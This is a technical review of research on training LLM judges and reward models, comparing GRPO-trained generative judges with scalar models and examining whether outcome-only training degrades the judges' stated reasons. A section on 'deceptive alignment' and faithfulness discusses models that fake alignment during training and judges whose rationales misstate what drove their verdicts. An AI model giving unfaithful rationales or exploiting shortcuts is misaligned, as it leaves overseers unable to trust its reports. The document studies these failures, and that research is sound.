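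In a separate run, accuracy under GRPO rose slowly at first, from 59.7% to 61.5% after 50 steps and 64.5% after 100. At that point, after 1,600 inputs at 16 per step, the method still appeared no better than distillation. Accuracy then rose to 71.5% after 200 steps, 79.2% after 250, and 82.3% after 300.

These figures measure agreement with another model. Raychev and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on labels derived from Reddit votes, then had it label the pairs for the smaller judges. The evaluator matched the votes on 79% of the validation pairs. The judges were validated on the same stories, so a judge that agrees with the evaluator 83.2% of the time could match the votes on anything from about 62% to 96% of pairs. If the two models' errors were independent, the figure would be

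$$0.832 \times 0.79 + 0.168 \times 0.21 \approx 0.69$$

A model's labels are probably also easier to learn than people's, because they reflect a single set of preferences. Qwen3-32B had presumably not learned those preferences when it wrote the rationales for distillation, which would explain why imitating it helped so little. Much of the 18.5-point gap between distillation and GRPO may come from learning the evaluator's preferences.

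Answer-only judges can also learn the evaluator's preferences, so they make a fairer comparison. Raychev and colleagues trained answer-only and reasoning judges at 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes, by varying margins, and both kinds did far better than untrained models. As with RM-R1, the answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the difference in training method may explain some or all of the advantage.

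### Where scalar models do better

Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO. They trained several kinds of reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, on pairs about following complex instructions, and on pairs of mathematics solutions. Each task had its own training set of 14,000 to 20,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of their four base models. GRAM is an answer-only judge, and BTPO (Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization) is Feng and colleagues' own likelihood-based method.

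| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: help and harm | Qwen2.5 7B: instructions | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Llama 3.1 8B: help and harm | Llama 3.1 8B: instructions | Llama 3.1 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley–Terry) | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| GRAM | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| GRPO, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
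| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The scalar model beat both GRPO judges on all three tasks with all four base models. Feng and colleagues conclude that earlier judges fail because they treat a preference as a problem with a checkable answer.

A simpler explanation is that a judge that scores 50.2% after training on mathematics pairs has probably failed to give readable verdicts. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picked the right solution in 62.9% of PPE's MATH pairs before any training as a judge. Feng and colleagues used no example rationales to teach the format, and they raised any score below 50% to 50%, noting that formatting errors typically cause such scores.

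To test whether formatting was the problem, Feng and colleagues tried the published 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had learned its format through distillation. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instructions and 55.0% on mathematics, and further training on their data barely helped. This is better evidence against GRPO judges, but it is hard to reconcile with the same judge's 67.0% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. Their prompt for pairwise judges also omits the rubric instructions used to train RM-R1, which may have lowered its accuracy if they used that prompt here.

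The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are stronger evidence for scalar models. No pairwise judge scored close to 50% on them, yet the scalar models led by 2.1 to 6.1 points. A scalar model can be the better choice when a developer has thousands of human labels of the same kind as those in the test.

BTPO had an advantage over the GRPO judges because its score is the probability of a "Yes", so it can't make formatting errors. Comparing BTPO with the scalar models is fairer, since they always produce a score too. BTPO won all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.4 to 2.7 on instructions and 3.1 to 9.1 on mathematics. With test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs, the smaller gaps could individually be chance, but the pattern is consistent. (A second table in the paper gives slightly different scores for BTPO with Qwen2.5 7B, but they don't change the ranking.)

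BTPO also shows that training can make rationales more useful for reaching a verdict. Feng and colleagues gave a scalar model rationales from an untrained Llama 3.2 3B to read along with each response, which changed its accuracy by less than one point on every task. BTPO, which trained the same model to write its own rationales, scored higher than the scalar model with the untrained rationales, by 1.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.8 on instructions and 3.5 on mathematics.

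DeepSeek's scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, also outscored its judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, on PPE. Both learned from about 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar model scored 68.3% on PPE Preference and 66.7% on PPE Correctness, compared with 64.7% and 59.8% for the judge. Combining 32 judgements per pair raised the judge's scores to 67.2% and 63.2%, still below the scalar model's. Reinforcement learning did improve the judge, from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB.

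Generative judges can also beat scalar models trained on the same labels. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from Llama 3.2 3B on 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3, and the judge was clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judge learned by imitating the annotators' written reasons, without reinforcement learning. The scalar model was trained only on the labels, so the judge had more information to learn from.

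### Gains by subject

RM-Bench shows where RM-R1 does well because it separates easy pairs, in which the right response has the more elaborate style, from hard pairs, in which the wrong one does. The table shows some of the scores Chen and colleagues report, in per cent.

| Model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B, scalar | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 44.8 |
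| GPT-4o, not trained as a judge | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 91.7 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| JudgeLRM | 59.9 | 59.9 | 51.9 | 87.3 | 73.2 | 54.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen2.5 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 59.7 |
| RM-R1 7B, from an R1-distilled model | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen2.5 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 70.4 |
| RM-R1 32B, from an R1-distilled model | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 89.5 | 76.7 |

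The best RM-R1 model outscores INF-ORM, a scalar model more than twice its size, by 26 points in mathematics, 17 in code and 8 in chat, but by less than one in safety. Most of its advantage comes from the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. It leads by 32 points on those pairs and by 9 on pairs of medium difficulty. INF-ORM does worse than chance on the hard pairs, so it must often choose the more elaborate response. GPT-4o, which was not trained as a judge, was also less misled by style than INF-ORM, so part of RM-R1's resistance to style may come from being a generative model.

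#### Does the judge solve the problem?

The gains in mathematics probably come largely from the judge's ability to solve the problem. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs scores 83.9% in mathematics, higher than the 32-billion-parameter version built on an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, though it is much weaker in chat, code and safety. The larger judge's prompt tells it to solve the problem first and the smaller judge's doesn't, so the ability to solve problems seems to matter more than the instruction.

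J1's baselines support this. The original Llama 70B scored 69.5% on RM-Bench. General training in reasoning on R1's outputs, with no practice at judging, raised the score by 11.3 points to 80.8%, while J1 scored 82.7%, a gain of 13.2 points. On PPE Correctness, general training gained 5.4 points and J1 gained 7.2. On RewardBench, which contains more chat and safety, general training gained only 1.5 points and J1 gained 7.9, so practice at judging mattered far more there.

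Familiarity with the problems may also help. J1's training pairs include 5,000 built from the MATH dataset, and the 70-billion-parameter judge improved most on PPE's MATH pairs, from 73.1% to 86.0%. On the other four parts of PPE Correctness, which cover general knowledge, science, programming and precise instructions, it gained 4.7 to 6.9 points.

All of this evidence is indirect. Researchers could test the idea directly by recording the judge's own solution to each problem and checking whether its verdict is right more often when that solution is correct.

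#### Does supervised training fail where judging needs reasoning?

The plain answer-only judge trails RM-R1 by 7.1 points on RMB, which covers everyday requests, but by only 3.7 on RM-Bench, which Chen and colleagues consider the most reasoning-intensive of their three benchmarks. JudgeLRM argues that supervised fine-tuning helps least where judging needs the most reasoning, which implies that the gap should be largest on RM-Bench.

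The gains from J1's training don't correspond to the amount of reasoning either. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge improved by 34.2 points in hard chat, 21.2 in safety, 9.2 in reasoning and 0.2 in ordinary chat. Many of RewardBench's hard chat pairs contain a polished answer to a slightly different request. Whitehouse and colleagues made most of J1's training pairs the same way, so its training covered this kind of error.

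Similarity to the training data may also explain why scalar models perform unevenly on reasoning tasks. INF-ORM scores 99.1% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, higher than RM-R1, but only 65.6% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs. Feng and colleagues' scalar models did better on mathematics than on human preferences, after training on mathematics pairs of the same general type as the test pairs. Models trained only on labels can evidently learn to recognise familiar kinds of mistake without writing out any reasoning. They seem to have more trouble when the mistakes are unfamiliar or the wrong answer looks better, and in those cases a judge that can work out the answer has an advantage.

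JudgeLRM generalised poorly. Reinforcement learning made it much better at matching human labels on PandaLM, but its average of 64.3% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB was the lowest in Chen and colleagues' main comparison. It learned from GPT-4's scores, and on RM-Bench it was less accurate than GPT-4o in all four subjects.

### Model size

The versions of RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5 are more accurate at larger sizes, averaging 73.9% at 7 billion parameters, 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion. Some reward models don't improve with size. InternLM2's scalar model, for example, averages 73.9% at 7 billion parameters and 73.6% at 20 billion.

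Chen and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from the training, relative to their starting scores. They fitted a straight line to the results at the three sizes, extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters, and described the trend as a scaling law. Three model sizes are too few to support that claim, and J1's training helped the larger model less, adding 16.2 points on RewardBench at 8 billion parameters and 7.9 at 70 billion.

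The larger Llama had fewer errors left to correct, so it helps to look at the share of errors that training removed:

| Benchmark | Errors removed, 8B | Errors removed, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 53% | 54% |
| RM-Bench | 42% | 43% |
| PPE Correctness | 10% | 21% |

By this measure, the larger model benefited about as much as the smaller one on two benchmarks and twice as much on the third. The training clearly still works on larger models, at least up to 70 billion parameters, but there is little evidence that it works better on them.

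### Longer rationales and more votes

A developer can also use more computation for each verdict. Chen and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, and tested each under its training limit. Accuracy rose with the limit. They take this as evidence that long reasoning helps, but DeepSeek had trained the base model to write long chains of reasoning. With a limit of 512 tokens, it would often have run out of space before reaching a verdict, which counts as an error. J1 still did well with rationales that settled at around 500 tokens, so a judge that has learned to be brief may not need thousands.

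The other option is to sample several judgements and take a majority vote. With 32 samples per pair, J1's accuracy on PPE rose from 59.8% to 61.3% at 8 billion parameters and from 69.6% to 70.4% at 70 billion. Raychev and colleagues also found only modest gains from 5 or 16 votes.

Voting has little effect because it corrects only random errors. A majority of 31 independent votes will be right about 87% of the time if the judge has a 60% chance of being right about a pair, but only about 13% of the time if it has a 40% chance. A small overall gain therefore suggests that the judge makes most of its mistakes consistently. Voting helped more on mathematics, raising the smaller J1's accuracy on PPE's MATH pairs from 70.0% to 76.6%, perhaps because slips in calculation vary from one attempt to the next.

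Extra samples help pointwise judges far more than pairwise ones. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the 70-billion-parameter pointwise J1 from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, and from 60.7% to 81.9% on the benchmark's programming pairs. Much of the overall gain comes from breaking ties. Before averaging, the judge tied on 13.7% of the PPE Correctness pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 71.9%. The remaining three points or so reflect better judgement. With averaging, the pointwise J1 also did slightly better than the pairwise J1 with 32 votes, which reached 73.7%.

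### Which models led in 2025

The RM-R1 and J1 papers show how these judges ranked against other models in 2025. The table gives the highest percentage score in either paper for each benchmark, with one judgement per response or pair.

| Benchmark | Leading model | Type | Best judge trained with rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | INF-ORM 70B, 95.1 | Scalar | J1 70B, 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | DeepSeek-R1, 88.6 | General reasoning model | RM-R1 32B, 83.9 |
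| RMB | GPT-4o, 73.8 | General model | RM-R1 32B, 73.0 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | DeepSeek-R1, 68.9 | General reasoning model | J1 70B, 60.0 |
| PPE Preference | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, 68.3 | Scalar | J1 70B, 66.3 |
| PPE Correctness | DeepSeek-R1, 76.5 | General reasoning model | J1 70B, 72.9 |

The specially trained judges don't lead on any of the six tests. Scalar models come first on RewardBench and on votes from Chatbot Arena, while DeepSeek-R1 comes first on the three tests that depend most on finding errors. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, RM-R1 has the highest average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB because it does fairly well on all three, whereas the leading scalar models are weaker on RM-Bench. That comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, about ten times as many as J1 and twenty times as many as RM-R1. Developers have since released much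 stronger general models, so these rankings are probably out of date.

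## Whether the training makes the reasons better

Whitehouse and colleagues believe their judge, J1, became more accurate because it reasons better. They point to the criteria, reference answers and rechecks in its rationales. Most of these steps are in the default prompt, which also led to richer rationales than a second prompt with instructions to plan the evaluation and then carry it out.

These observations show what a trained judge can write, but not whether training changed it, because Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often the untrained Llama models took the same steps under the same prompt. A judge can also take these steps badly, by writing a wrong reference answer or repeating its original mistake in a recheck. The RM-R1 judge that compared two answers about sickle-cell disease chose sensible criteria but made false medical claims when applying them. To find out whether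 training improves the reasons, researchers need to assess them against a standard both before and after it.

### Scoring a rationale against human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues use the reasons that annotators wrote for HelpSteer3. They took 250 response pairs each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into separate reasons. GPT-5 kept specific faults that the comments supported with evidence, and dropped vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The researchers then kept only pairs with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37 per pair. They also built a smaller test of 207 creative-writing pairs, after removing those on which three annotators disagreed.

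The judge has to list its reasons in order of importance before its verdict. In tests it must give a fixed number, such as five, so that it can't raise its score by writing a long list. A second language model, the matcher, compares the two lists and gives each pairing of human reason $i$ with judge's reason $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A full match scores 1, a remark that barely touches the issue scores 0.25, and a vague or contradictory remark scores 0. Each reason can be used in only one match, so a single broad complaint can't count for several human reasons. The total for a pair comes from the best possible matching $\pi$:

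$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers over $N$ pairs, where $R_h^{(k)}$ is the list of human reasons for pair $k$:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

This measures recall, so a false reason affects the judge's score only by taking up a place in its list. The limit of five reasons also caps the score for some pairs. For example, if humans gave seven reasons, the judge can recover at most 71% of them.

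In the example with advertisements for Tips, both OpenAI models chose response B, as the expert had. Their scores for the four human reasons were as follows:

| Expert's reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | 1 | 0 |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | 0 | 0 |
| A goes over 100 characters | 1 | 0 |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | 1 | 0 |
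| Share recovered | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

The fourth reason counts against the response the expert preferred, so a judge that only argues for the winner can't get full marks.

o3-mini touched on the expert's third reason only by repeating B's heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking it. A count shows that the heading is true. Three of A's four advertisements exceed the limit with hashtags included, but none does without them. Trusting the heading did no harm here, but it would favour a response that falsely claimed to meet the limit.

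Wang and colleagues scored 19 models this way, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

### What outcome-only training did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. Rationale consistency, the share of human reasons the judge recovered, fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which was not part of the training. Throughout training, the verdict reward was almost the same as in a comparison run that also rewarded the reasons, so a developer who watched only that reward would not have noticed the decline.

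The judge's reasons also became vaguer. Before training, most pointed to something specific in a response, such as where an error occurred. Afterwards, more of them named a fault without locating it or made a general remark, for instance that one response was more detailed.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 look for seven flaws in every reason. The examples in this table are invented to fit the advertising pair.

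| Flaw | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone | "B's emoji make it lively." |
| Generic correctness | Calls a response more correct without evidence | "B follows the instructions better." |
| Generic relevance | Calls a response more relevant without pointing to content | "B is closer to what the user wanted." |
| One-sided praise | Praises one response without comparing it with the other | "B names the product in every slogan." |
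| Unfalsifiable | Can't be checked against the responses | "B would win more customers." |
| Non sequitur | Draws a conclusion that doesn't follow | "B is shorter, so it is more accurate." |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with another reason in the list | "B has too many hashtags", after "B has no hashtags" |

One-sided praise rose the most, from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons about style and reasons that nobody could check also became more common. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trained judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. That may be so, but the wording of a reason doesn't show whether the judge had already picked a winner. The table's example of one-sided praise is true and relevant, and a reader can easily fill in the missing comparison, that A never names the product.

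The shift towards praise may explain part of the fall in rationale consistency. GPT-5 was told to keep only faults when it split the HelpSteer3 comments, so a judge that expresses the same differences as praise for the winner may match fewer items. This can't explain the whole fall, because the creative-writing lists include strengths as well as faults, and rationale consistency fell further there.

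A stronger claim in the paper is that the outcome-only judge gives up careful checking and relies on cues that take less work. But the larger of the two outcome-only judges scored 95.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, which it could hardly have done without working through the problems. The judges could write up to 12,000 tokens, far more than a list of reasons needs, so they may still have done some of the checking in the text before the list and then summarized it carelessly.

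#### A judge that started from good examples

Chen, Huang and colleagues reported a similar decline in *RIGHTDIFF*. They first trained a Qwen3-8B judge to imitate 50,000 structured judgements, which list the differences between two responses, mark which ones matter, and turn those into criteria. They then trained it for 200 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict. In the table, "core evidence" means the differences and criteria in a reference judgement, and "spurious correctness" means correct verdicts without matching evidence. All figures are percentages, and the first column is for a model only prompted to use the same format.

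| Measure | Prompt only | After imitation | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| Recall of core evidence | 42.1 | 68.3 | 54.1 |
| Spurious correctness | 27.6 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench | – | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | – | 73.5 | 71.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised the judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 0.6 points but reversed about half of the gain in recall from imitation. The judge still gave better reasons than the prompted model. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the rationales close to the examples the judge had imitated.

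A judge that learned to rely on appearances should do worse on RM-Bench's polished wrong answers. The 1.7-point drop is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence by itself because two J1 runs with equivalent rewards differed by more than that on the same benchmark.

The judge also listed 22% fewer differences per pair after outcome-only training, 2.5 on average instead of 3.2. Recall fell by 21%, and much of that drop could therefore come from shorter lists rather than worse choices about what to include. Shorter lists would also raise spurious correctness, since each one has fewer chances to contain a match. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of reasons in their tests.

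#### A less uniform result

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) illustrates spurious correctness with a user who says that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, while response B explains the physiology of stage fright. The reference judgement prefers A for its empathy. The judge also prefers A, but only because bullet points are easier to scan.

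Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. They tested the judges on HelpSteer3, PPE Preference and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Spurious correctness here is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the main reason in the reference. The last column gives the share of all pairs where both the verdict and the reasons were right. Each cell shows the percentage before and after training.

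| Judge | Test | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Verdict and reasons right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B | PPE Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
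| 14B | PPE Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

The larger judge clearly got worse at giving reasons. Its spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on every test, while its accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The smaller judge's spurious correctness barely changed, and on RewardBench 2 its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, so it reached well-reasoned correct verdicts more often than before. Outcome-only training can thus add sound judgements when it adds enough correct ones. Lai and colleagues don't explain why the two sizes differed so much, and with only one training run of each, the difference could be due to chance.

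They also tested two published versions of RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters. On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 32.9% for the version trained to imitate rationales from Claude and o3, and 50.7% for the version built on a model trained on R1's outputs, although their accuracies were within two points of each other. Training on good example rationales may have a lasting effect on a judge's reasons. But the two versions also use different prompts, and there are no scores from before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how the reward affected either version.

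All three groups trained Qwen3 models, and each used the outcome-only judge as the baseline for its own method, which also rewards reasons. None of them measured reasons before and after training for J1, which is built on Llama.

### Weaknesses in the measurements

All these scores depend on a language model to decide whether two reasons match. Wang and colleagues scored the same models with two matchers, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, and the results typically differed by 0.006, much less than the falls of 0.04 and 0.07 after training. However, both matchers could make the same mistakes. The researchers also inspected 93 cases by hand, but they were checking how well GPT-5 had split the comments, not how well the matcher had paired the reasons.

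The human lists are also incomplete. In one HelpSteer3 pair, the user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, whose ministers included Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd. One annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the pair and mentioned Douglas Hurd, that reason matched nothing on the list. It lost no marks because it still recovered all three listed reasons, but a judge with less room for extra reasons could have. Some of the 60% of reasons that even the best models miss may also reflect what the annotators chose to write down.

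Annotators may rationalise too. Someone who liked a response's tone might write about its accuracy, because accuracy sounds like a better reason. HelpSteer3 records the reasons annotators gave for their preferences, which may not be the actual causes. A judge that matches those reasons has learned to explain a choice the way annotators do.

Recall measured against references written by a model may also depend partly on writing style. For *RIGHTDIFF*, Qwen3.7-Max wrote the reference evidence from pairs on which the human annotators agreed, and an earlier Qwen model had written the examples that the judge imitated. Imitation may therefore have raised the judge's recall partly by teaching it to describe differences as a Qwen model would. Reinforcement learning could then have lowered recall just by changing that style, even if the judge noticed the same differences.

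Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro both to write the references and to decide whether a judge's reasons matched them. When Gemini 3 Pro was itself the judge, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three tests. Its rate on PPE Preference was 1.6%, although its verdicts agreed with only 62.7% of the votes. For PPE Preference and RewardBench 2, they also gave it the label before it wrote each reference. Nobody recorded why the PPE Preference voters chose as they did, so the references for that test are plausible guesses at their reasons.

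Lai and colleagues accept that a pair of responses can have several valid explanations, but reply that other strong models also agree with the references, with GPT-5 in thinking mode at 6.9% on PPE Preference and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 8.3%. This is a fair reply to the worry that the references are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the references give the voters' own reasons, since strong models may arrive at the same sensible explanation.

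Most of these problems affect a judge equally before and after training, so they distort its scores more than the change between them. A change of style is the exception, and outcome-only training may well cause one. This makes the creative writing results the hardest to dismiss, because they rest on a fixed number of human reasons that include praise as well as faults. They also show the larger of the two drops that Wang and colleagues found.

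### "Deceptive alignment" without intent

Wang and colleagues call spurious correctness "deceptive alignment". They borrowed the term from work on a more worrying possibility, that a model has its own goal, understands that it is being trained, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal.

A judge can choose the right response for the wrong reasons without any deception or awareness of being in training, because training can reinforce a shortcut such as picking the longer response. In the advertising example, o3-mini's stated reasons include emoji and a heading. Researchers can count shallow reasons like these because they appear in the judges' written explanations.

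A judge would be harder to catch if it picked B for its layout but cited the missing product name and the character limit as its reasons. It would score well on rationale consistency even though its rationale misstated why it chose B. The judge could do this without intending to deceive. Language models are trained on many arguments for conclusions their authors had already reached, and can produce more on request. Think-J's critic did this when its developers told it which response to defend.

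### Whether the verdict depends on the rationale

A rationale is faithful if it reports what the verdict depended on, whether or not it resembles a human's. *Judging the Justification* points out that a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. Even a valid argument for the right verdict may have played no part in reaching it. For example, Wang and colleagues prompted the judge during training to predict which response human experts would favour, so the reasons it gave could also be a prediction about the experts.

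The direct way to test faithfulness is to change or remove the rationale while keeping the two responses the same, and see whether the verdict changes. None of the studies of outcome-only training did this, so the evidence has to come from related models.

#### Removing or replacing the reasoning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Agentic Critical Training*, although their models compared actions rather than responses to a user. For tasks such as household chores and online shopping, they trained models to choose the better of two next actions, one taken by an expert and the other proposed by the model before this training. As with RM-R1 and J1, the main reward depended only on the choice, not the reasoning.

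When the trained model had to choose without writing its reasoning, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%. The reasoning helped, but the model could make most of its correct choices without it. When the researchers inserted a wrong rationale, the untrained model followed it 81.75% of the time and the trained model 28.25%.

This result suggests the trained model is robust, because a model that can overrule a bad argument is harder to mislead. But it also raises doubts about faithfulness. If a choice often stays the same when the stated reasons are replaced with wrong ones, a reader can't rely on those reasons to learn why the model made that choice. The trained model may also have noticed the error and reasoned past it, in which case its choice still depended on reasoning, but not on the inserted text.

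Removing reasoning is a cruder test than replacing it. *CRoS* (2026), a study of general reasoning models, notes that cutting a chain of reasoning short also removes information the model had worked out, so the answer may change because that information is missing. This could explain part of the 5.75-point drop above. The study also found that models rewarded for sensitivity to such cuts wrote shorter and less useful reasoning, and that their answers became easier to change because they were closer to guesses.

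*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) used replacement with a judge whose reasoning is compressed into internal vectors instead of written as text. The researchers changed one criterion in the judge's instructions for 398 pairs, so that it favoured a particular response. When the judge both reasoned and decided under the new criterion, its log-odds moved towards that response by 4.58 on average. When the researchers kept the original instructions and swapped in only the reasoning produced under the new criterion, the log-odds still moved by 2.75, enough to turn an even chance into 94%. The first part of the reasoning had little effect, and the effect grew as they swapped in more.

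Much of that judge's preference clearly came from its reasoning. Written rationales might work the same way, but a judge that writes text can also base its verdict directly on the responses.

#### Changing a cue that shouldn't matter

Researchers can also change something irrelevant in the input instead of editing the rationale. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five judges, all models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with no special training. Each judge saw two summaries of the same document, with labels attributing each one to a language model or an older program. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so the labels were no reason to prefer either.

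With the default prompt, judges that saw false labels and then the true ones changed their verdicts 76 to 85% of the time. A stricter procedure made them write notes with quotations first and then score the summaries from those notes alone, which cut this to 5 to 22%. Some of the drop may come from ties, because judges under the stricter procedure called most of the near-identical summaries a tie and so had little to revise. That makes the drop weaker evidence that reasons can keep a verdict stable if the judge has to commit to them early.

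Explanations also changed when false labels did not change the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report an average shift of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, a shift that large would make the old and new explanations nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible for two comments on the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Either way, something evidently affected the explanations without changing the verdicts.

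The default prompt called for the verdict before the explanation, so those explanations couldn't have influenced the verdicts. RM-R1 and J1 write their rationales first, so their rationales could influence the verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues treat stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

#### Looking inside the judge

A judge's internal activations can contain information that its output doesn't reveal. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the response that looks better is worse. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

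They distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a preference can be read from the judge's activations, that changing the activations can change the verdict, and that the judge actually used the information in reaching its verdict. Their experiments establish the first two but not the third. The same caution applies to written reasons. A rationale that contains the decisive fault shows that the judge could produce it, and a successful replacement test would show that such text can change the verdict, but neither shows what determined the verdict in a particular case.

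Mukherjee and Sitaram found internal pathways that carry position and length bias, and could weaken the bias by switching those pathways off. They didn't examine rationales, but their methods could help test them. If switching off the length pathway reversed a verdict whose rationale had cited only factual errors, the rationale would have left out something that affected the verdict. Researchers could count such cases in the same judge before and after training it on preference labels.

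## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse, so several groups now reward the reasons too. A short program can check a verdict by comparing two letters, but it can't determine whether "A leaves out the product name" and "only B mentions Tips" make the same point, so most of these groups use a second language model as part of the reward. Their designs differ mainly in where the standard for a good reason comes from and in how much reward a judge gets when only its verdict or only its reasons are right.

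### Multiplying the two scores

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues treat the judge's reasons as an ordered list. A matching model pairs each of them with at most one human reason, as in their tests of rationale consistency. The score is average precision, a measure borrowed from research on search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot I(k)$$

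Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $I(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that have one. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match. The shares at those ranks are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1 + 0.67 + 0.75}{4} = 0.60$$

The same three matches would score 0.75 at ranks 1 to 3 and 0.36 at ranks 3 to 5.

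The final reward is $R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$, where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The list that scored 0.60 therefore gets a final reward of 0 if the verdict is wrong. A correct verdict with no matching reasons, such as a lucky guess, also gets 0.

This changes the training signal GRPO gets from a group of rollouts. Suppose three of eight rollouts reach the correct verdict with reasons that score 0.6, three reach it with reasons that score 0.2, and two get it wrong. Their advantages are +1.22, −0.41 and −1.22, so the update makes the second set of rollouts less likely even though their verdicts are right. If all eight verdicts are right, an outcome reward gives every rollout an advantage of zero and the judge learns nothing from the group, but the hybrid reward can still favour the rollouts with better reasons.

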